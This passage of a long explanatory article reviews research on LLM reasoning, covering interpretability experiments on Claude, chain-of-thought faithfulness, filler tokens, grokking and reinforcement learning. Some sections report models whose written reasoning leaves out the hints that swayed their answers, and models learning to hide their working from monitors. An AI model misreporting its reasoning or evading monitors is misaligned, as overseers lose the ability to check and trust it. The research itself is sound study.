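Some intermediate results are plans. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead but looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

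Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the rhyming couplet's second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected the words that led up to it, such as "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

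The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Claude may have improvised in the rest, or the 30 million features may not have included ones for the words it had planned. Even so, the experiments show that a model trained to predict the next token can plan more than one token ahead.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the experiment on the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and another to turn the English back into an activation. The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can accurately reconstruct the original. The researchers measured success as

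fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of that of always guessing the average activation.

At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, then shifted the model's activation in the direction of the difference between them. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Edits like this worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

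The descriptions are in ordinary English and, unlike features, can each express more than one concept. Anthropic uses the method mainly to audit its models, for instance to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. But the descriptions can be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description wrongly stated that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The copy that writes the descriptions is also a capable language model, so it could guess "rabbit" from an activation that represents only a carrot and the words "grab it". The descriptions are therefore best treated as suggestions about what to test, and the evidence that Claude had planned the rhyme comes from the edits.

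### The Jacobian lens

The Spanish experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

An older tool, the logit lens, takes a vector from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one, so that the network's final step turns it into scores for words. This works badly in early layers, which represent information differently. The new method corrects for the difference. The researchers measured how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer:

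J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the matrix the network uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and norm rescales the vector first. A matrix of such derivatives is called a Jacobian, hence the name Jacobian lens. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to a single prompt. The lens produces a ranked list of words for each position and layer.

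For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vectors and left everything else unchanged. A vector with five units of "spider" and one of "ant", for example, would then have one of "spider" and five of "ant". Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

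They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that followed from the replacement in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so Claude was using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the pattern for "ant" already contained some "6" and the swap was feeding Claude the answer, because both kinds of swap should then have taken effect at the same depth.

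Longer chains also appeared. When Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. The researchers confirmed this order by intervening at the same depths.

The study also shows that most of the information a network holds about a concept may have little direct effect on its answer. The researchers made a probe for each unspoken concept in 90 two-hop questions and split each probe into two parts. The part made up of patterns the lens can read typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

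The researchers tested whether Claude has a separate copy of each fact for every kind of question. While it processed prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, they replaced its internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". All four answers changed to the right ones for China, so the different computations must have used the same representation. But only 76 of 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers in some other way, or its patterns for them may not match the ones the lens finds.

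The lens has other limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to human readers. It also treats the concepts as unordered, so a list with "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would not show which animal was chasing the other. McCoy and colleagues' equation captures that kind of structure. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters, although it has released code that works on open-weight models.

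In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns that the lens could read at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when they removed the patterns across a wide band of layers. Its accuracy on GSM8K problems also fell a lot when it had to answer directly, but much less when it could write out its working. The researchers' explanation is that the written steps hold some of the intermediate results, so the model needs to keep fewer of them in its activations.

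## Whether the written chain of thought does the work

Written steps may store some of a model's intermediate results, but that bears on only one of three claims people make about chains of thought. The first is that models get more answers right when they write a chain. The second is that the steps cause the answer, so changing a step can change the answer. The third is that the chain is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what led to the answer.

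Suppose a model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answers 9. If it had computed 9 before writing anything, the steps didn't cause the answer. If it copied 9 from an answer key in the prompt and wrote a calculation to match, the steps are also a false account of where the answer came from.

The first claim is well established for some tasks. Pan and colleagues describe a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which chains of thought helped a lot with mathematics and symbolic logic, but helped much less with other subjects and sometimes lowered accuracy there. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the method works, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful and a lot of it can be removed. So the dispute is mostly about the second and third claims.

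### Planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the third claim. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

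In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The result also depends on the method of measurement, since three ways of classifying the same chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers to users.

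How often a model mentions a hint also depends on what the hint contains. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave out the hint and still be a truthful account of part of the process. In their tests of small Llama and Gemma models, at least 80% of the chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. Replacing those chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many tests, and 60% in one, so some of these chains had affected the answer. A hint can also work through a chain that never mentions it. The remark about the professor may lead the model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to choose B. In that case the second claim is true, and the third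 is only partly true.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They drew many chains for each question and found that with 16 attempts, Gemma had a chance of nearly 0.9 of mentioning the professor at least once. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each chain mentions the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one mention is

1 − (1 − p)^16

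With p = 0.13, this is already 0.89, so the result is compatible with 87% of chains not mentioning the professor. A user normally sees only one chain. For hints hidden in metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the steps have to be correct to be useful. The group trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models were trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. Others were also trained on the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find those solutions. For each cell it considers, A* records the number of moves from the start, g, and an estimate of the moves still needed, h. It then explores the cell with the lowest g + h. A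 cell four moves from the start, with the goal two columns and one row away, has g = 4 and h = 3, so g + h = 7.

The researchers trained a third group of models on the same mazes and solutions, but paired each maze with the A* trace from a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the models trained on solutions alone found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those trained on correct traces and 83.3% for those trained on shuffled traces. The gap between correct and shuffled traces was larger on a second type of maze, where the models found a correct path 56.2% and 89.1% of the time, respectively.

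The researchers swapped the traces only in the training data, although people sometimes describe the experiment as if the swap happened while the model was answering. In the test, each model wrote its own trace before its solution, and the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. Their improvement of more than 70 percentage points over models trained on solutions alone therefore can't have come from searching the maze correctly in the trace. It may have come from the extra forward passes or from some effect of the traces on training, and the experiment doesn't show which.

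Even models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution after writing an invalid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solution made this more common. On the second type of maze, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But the checking program rejects a trace for a single mistake, so an invalid trace may still contain a mostly sound search. Testing whether a model uses its trace requires changing the trace after the model has written it.

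### Altered and deleted steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with open-weight reasoning models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how probable its original answer still was. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is

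score = ½ (|a − b| + |c − d|)

Here a is the probability of the original answer when the step and the earlier steps are intact, and b is the probability when only the step is altered. When the earlier steps are altered, c is the probability with the step intact and d is the probability with the step altered too. If a = 0.95, b = 0.94, c = 0.30 and d = 0.10, the score is ½ (0.01 + 0.20) = 0.105. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

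On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Nemotron's accuracy largely held up when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest, but it fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers put errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the check had no effect on the model's wrong answer.

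The percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The model has to answer right after the step being tested, so the first step of a long solution can score close to zero because the model can't yet answer with or without it. Later steps do tend to score higher. Deleting steps from a finished chain can also make a useful step look useless. With 23 − 20 = 3 deleted, the model can still read the answer from 3 + 6 = 9, but it may have needed the first equation to write the second.

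Another of their experiments avoids this problem. After they trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains, its average response length on MATH problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. About a third of the text was evidently unnecessary, even while the model was working on the problems.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), Fangwei Zhu, Peiyi Wang and Zhifang Sui tested which parts of a chain of thought matter. On multiplication and similar tasks, they removed everything except numbers and symbols, and accuracy hardly changed. When they altered an intermediate number, the later steps and the answer changed to match. Their model was small and trained for these tasks, but it used the written numbers much as a program uses variables.

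*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens in a chain of thought as a record that carries a computation from one forward pass to the next. It warns that what the tokens encode for the model may differ from what they mean in English.

### Dots in place of steps

If the wording of a chain of thought matters little, a row of dots might work just as well. Dots didn't improve LaMDA's performance in 2022, and an Anthropic team found no benefit in its own models in 2023. But in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to use dots to solve two algorithmic problems that they couldn't solve without intermediate tokens.

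For the dots to help, the models also had to train on written chains for the same task, and a network had to be able to compute the parts of those chains independently of each other. When each step depended on earlier ones, the models did no better with dots than without them on the longer problems.

This limit exists because the dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They give the network more positions to work in parallel, but no more layers. A written step also adds positions, and it carries a result back to the first layer for another pass through the network, which is where the extra computing power of a chain of thought comes from.

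Larger recent models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. They also tested open-weight models by putting dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. One of the models in the table below, Kimi K2.5, is a reasoning model, so they suppressed its written reasoning.

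| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. In one question, the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6 = 80. For questions like this, the researchers could read the first number from the activations at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the activations usually still contained the two numbers but not the sum.

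The researchers also copied the network's stored results for the dots from one question into another. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. The stored results for the dots therefore held information that the answer depended on. The researchers had picked tasks whose intermediate results are easy to name, so other hidden work may be harder to read.

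### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati proposes "approximate retrieval" to explain how intermediate text can help a model without describing any reasoning. In his account, a model absorbs a huge number of worked solutions during training and represents them by their similarities to one another. The intermediate tokens change the context, which makes the model more likely to retrieve and piece together a suitable solution. He told Quanta Magazine that he doubts a model describes its steps before solving a problem, because describing them would be much harder for a system trained this way than guessing the solution.

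His group set out the wider argument at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest thinking of a chain of thought as an addition A to the task prompt T that satisfies

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

Training teaches the model to produce a useful chain of thought for each task, and nothing requires that chain to make sense to a person. The group accepts that people can understand some chains, but says this may be an accident of the human writing in the training data. The group makes an exception for commands to outside tools, which the tools must be able to process. In one of the group's studies, people who saw a model's chain of thought or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers. The group would rather have users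 or other programs check the answer itself.

The inequality is true of any text that helps, including a correct derivation, so it can't be used to distinguish retrieval from step-by-step computation. Researchers can distinguish them by changing an intermediate result in the chain. If the chain only helped the model retrieve an answer, a slightly different number should work nearly as well, and there would be no particular reason for the answer to change to the one that follows from that number. In Zhu, Wang and Sui's experiment, the answer did change to the one that followed from the altered number. The maze results fit Kambhampati's view better. Models may use chains differently in different tasks, depending on what their training rewarded.

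Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that "aha" in a chain of thought can't mark a sudden realisation, because the next forward pass differs from the last only by that one token. But the pass that produced "aha" had processed all the text before it and may have detected a mistake in it. Only experiments on the model's activations could show whether it did.

### Tasks that need the written steps

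A hint like "a professor favours B" is so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write anything about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish a chain that justifies an answer from one that computes it. When they made the hints hard enough that the models had to work out the meaning, the models wrote out their working. The models could learn to hide this working, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

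METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. It varied the difficulty of hints like Anthropic's and found that when a model couldn't use a hint without writing out steps, its chain nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Both studies support the claim that if a task needs written steps, a reader will probably find them in the chain. This is a weaker claim than faithfulness, because the chain may still leave out why the model chose to use the hint.

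Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3's activations as it solved the chain of equations. When the model wrote out its working, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it. When it answered directly, all the values appeared at the position of the answer. This is some evidence, at least on this one task, that a model writing out its working computes each value at about the time it writes it.

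Which tasks need written steps depends on the model. The three-layer network that Liang and Pan trained stopped forming a complete internal chain at four operations. Gemini 3 Pro can answer some three-hop questions without writing any reasoning. As models improve, they will probably be able to do more without writing, so a task that requires written steps from one model may not require them from its successor.

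Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the reasoning happens in the chain of thought. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit-distance result had relied on a proof checker such as Lean, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. A long proof has many steps that depend on one another, so a model should need to write them out. If he is right that the model worked without outside checks, the result supports the second claim. It provides little evidence about the third, because OpenAI hasn't published the original chain.

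### From open models to frontier models

The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones. This limitation matters more for some experiments than for others.

The maze experiment is the hardest to extend to frontier models, because outsiders can't retrain them on shuffled traces. The group got largely consistent results when it fine-tuned a Qwen model, but that model is still small, at 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested very large models and found that larger models tended to write fewer decorative steps, though about a third of Kimi-K2.6's steps were still decorative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model, acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time, but Young found such large differences between models that this figure is a poor guide to any other.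 Hidden work on filler tokens seems to be more common in newer and larger models, although Qwen 3 480B gained little from them.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't delete or alter the steps. If outsiders plant a hint, they can look for mention of it only in the summary or the answer, and Young's figures of 87.5% and 28.6% show how much these can leave out.

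In ARC Prize's test, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in the system that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, which suggests the text contains something the model can use. But the score also rose sharply in that system with reasoning effort set to "none", so much of the improvement must have another cause.

Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. His doubt applies to a model of any size if its rewards, like R1-Zero's, don't depend on the reasoning steps.

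### Misreported reasoning

A model may be reasoning in its activations even when its written chain of thought is unfaithful. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, the network stored and used the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, although the dots in its output mentioned neither element. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but it had combined two intermediate results, an estimate and the final digit. A faithful chain can also involve little reasoning. For example, a model that writes "The professor says B, so I choose B" could be truthfully describing how it chose.

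People also misreport how they reach conclusions. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment where shoppers had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

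The comparison with the shoppers is limited because they explained their choice after making it. A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use what it has written, so even a chain that gives a false account of the process may contain numbers the model needs.

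## Training experiments: general methods or learned examples

A chain of thought can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, but the training data limits the possible explanations. If no training example contained the answer, the model can't have memorized it. Most researchers who want this kind of evidence train small models on data they made themselves.

### Grokking

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts about them. In English, two such facts might be "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", which together give the year Barack's wife was born. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and about 274,000 two-step conclusions. They held back other conclusions for testing, and chose 5% of the facts to appear in training only on their own, never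 as part of a two-step conclusion.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but had never scored above 9.2% on the held-back conclusions, so it had mostly memorised. The researchers kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps it got almost all of the held-back conclusions right. This delayed change from memorising to generalising is called grokking. Interventions showed that the activations representing the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) had little effect on the answer before grokking and a large effect afterwards.

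Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the network has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and 274,000 conclusions, or about 314,000 items. The general method looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones, so it needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training usually includes a penalty on large parameters, which slowly favours the method that stores less. If this explanation is right, more conclusions per fact should speed up grokking, and they did. With 18 conclusions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

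The same explanation accounts for the model's failure on questions that combined two of the set-aside facts, where it scored zero even after two million training steps. Its upper layers had stored only facts that served as a second step during training, so they lacked the set-aside facts. The same kind of network did apply its rule to set-aside facts when comparing two entities, a task in which neither fact depended on the other.

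*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that a model could use an unfamiliar fact as the first step but not as the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They largely removed it by making the upper and lower layers share parameters, which let the second step use facts stored for the first. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) compared a four-layer network that ran its layers twice with an ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation. Only the looped network learned to combine the set-aside facts.

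Even looped networks don't learn a rule they can apply to any fact. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues taught such networks 2,000 new facts after grokking. The networks could use a new fact as a first step almost at once, but needed much more training to use one as a second step. One network showed the usual late jump in accuracy without working out the intermediate entity, so a learning curve alone isn't enough to tell what a model has learned.

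### From invented facts to real ones

These experiments used arbitrary symbols, but the failure also occurs with sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Trained on the biographies alone, the models answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly but almost no two-step ones, such as when someone's closest friend was born. When the training text also combined facts about some of the people, accuracy on two-step questions rose to as much as 76% for that group but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else.

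Larger models have some of the same trouble with newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models including GPT-4o learned invented facts through extra training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Recent models do far better than older ones on questions about real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, though all the models were at or near chance on four steps. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it, and there is a small chance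 that the model sometimes still reasoned unseen.

These results are compatible with the small-model experiments. Ordinary text mentions well-known facts in many roles, which may give a large model the second copies that the small ones lacked. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that in large-scale training, grokking happens at different times for different subjects. A large model may therefore have a general method for some kinds of fact while still memorising others.

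### Chains of thought on unfamiliar problems

A model that can write "Tesla died at 86" has only one, familiar question left to answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University tested whether written steps solve the problem of unfamiliar combinations. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate string.

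The models were perfect on pairs of operations they had seen in training. When the researchers trained them on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, the models got 0.01% of the problems right. They typically wrote the first step correctly and then continued as if the problem were one of the familiar pairs.

In another test, the models trained only on changing the letters and then moving the first one to the end, and had to do the two steps in reverse order. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, and the models got every answer right, but their chain of thought was wrong every time. For APPLE, they wrote NCCYR as the intermediate string instead of PPLEA. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

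The team concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and offers a theorem in support:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems, the measure Højer used for invariance. The theorem is correct, but it only sets an upper limit on a model's error. The error can never exceed B anyway, so once Δ reaches ½ the theorem gives no information. Suppose a model trains on sums of three-digit numbers and is tested on sums of four-digit numbers. The two sets don't overlap, so Δ is 1, yet a model that had learned the general method would get every sum right. Only experiments can show whether a model has learned it.

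The experiments do show that these models hadn't learned a general method for combining operations. But there were only four possible pairs, so a general method would have been hardly more efficient than learning each pair separately. According to Wang and colleagues, a network stops memorising when the general method is much more efficient, which requires many more combinations. The models also soon mastered the unfamiliar pair when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training.

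In a revised version of the study, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection that small models may not represent large ones. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, then gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B extra training on the letter problems, and all of them failed in similar ways. Small size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failures, at least up to 14 billion parameters. But the largest commercial models also differ from these models in the variety of problems they train on, and the team acknowledges that nobody can measure how much a question differs from training data that companies keep secret.

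### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers with access to a company's data can work backwards from a finished model to the documents that shaped its answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the models' answers. They used influence functions, which approximate how the probability of an answer would change if a document were removed and the model retrained. Actually retraining the model for each document would have taken far too much computation.

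The researchers asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Missing data doesn't explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the results of individual steps in less influential documents.

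The influential documents tended to show how to solve problems of the same type. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included the formula or a program that applied it. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. The influential documents for factual questions mostly did not overlap.

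This is good evidence against the models retrieving stored answers. It is weaker evidence against Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", because a model could retrieve a worked solution and substitute new numbers. The influential documents are the kind of text it would need to do this. The study covered 5 million documents, a small sample of the training data, so it may have missed rarer and more influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the documents they found were so relevant. They also chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the findings may not extend to problems the models solve less reliably.

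Later researchers have applied the approach to harder problems and tested it by changing the training data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) extends influence functions to difficult mathematics and programming, and scores single sentences and tokens as well as whole documents. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of a network to particular training examples, then alters the training data to confirm that those examples affected how the parts formed. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned better from language, code and mathematics when they first trained on abstract, rule-based data. This suggests that a model can learn some general procedures separately from the subjects it later applies them to.

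### What reinforcement learning adds

Today's reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It clearly raises their scores, but it might do so by teaching them to solve new problems or by making them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

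pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems.

A hypothetical base model, one that has had no reinforcement learning, has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving each of nine problems in ten and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 81% |
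| 16 | 28% | 90% |
| 114 | 90% | 90% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 90% |

The trained model is far more useful, but when both models get 114 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves a larger share of the problems at least once.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such crossings in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. But a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has,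 and may narrow their range.

A model given many attempts can find the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that narrowed the answer down to 50 candidates and picked one at random would be right 2% of the time, like the imaginary base model, and would score 99.4% at 256 attempts without solving anything. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, though that sample is very small. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

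*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning. This conclusion and the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because training can make sound chains more common without ensuring that any particular chain is sound.

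This training might struggle to extend a model's range because, as with DeepSeek-R1, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in a group fails. With 16 attempts per group, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time succeeds at least once in 28% of groups. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.16%.

Longer training gives rare successes more chances to occur. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), enabled a model to solve problems that its base model could not. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could do this.

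Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix the lack of successes directly. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In each round of their own method, they found problems that a model almost never solved, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. Some of that gain must be due to the stronger model's solutions, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range. Still, each round used only 20 solutions, and companies can easily combine the two kinds of training.

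The distinction between reliability and new ability also fails on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the proof rises from about one in a million to 36%. With 256 attempts, the base model would succeed about 0.02% of the time and the trained model almost always. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but by the pass@256 standard the model can now prove a theorem it couldn't prove before.

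## New results in mathematics and research as evidence

Outsiders don't control a commercial model's training data, so they can't hold back examples to test it on. An open problem serves much the same purpose as a held-back example, because there is no published solution for the model to copy.

A solution counts as a new result only if the problem was still open. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that critics had accused OpenAI of overstating GPT-5's role in solving several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found published solutions that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems didn't know about, which was useful but was only retrieval.

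### The unit distance problem

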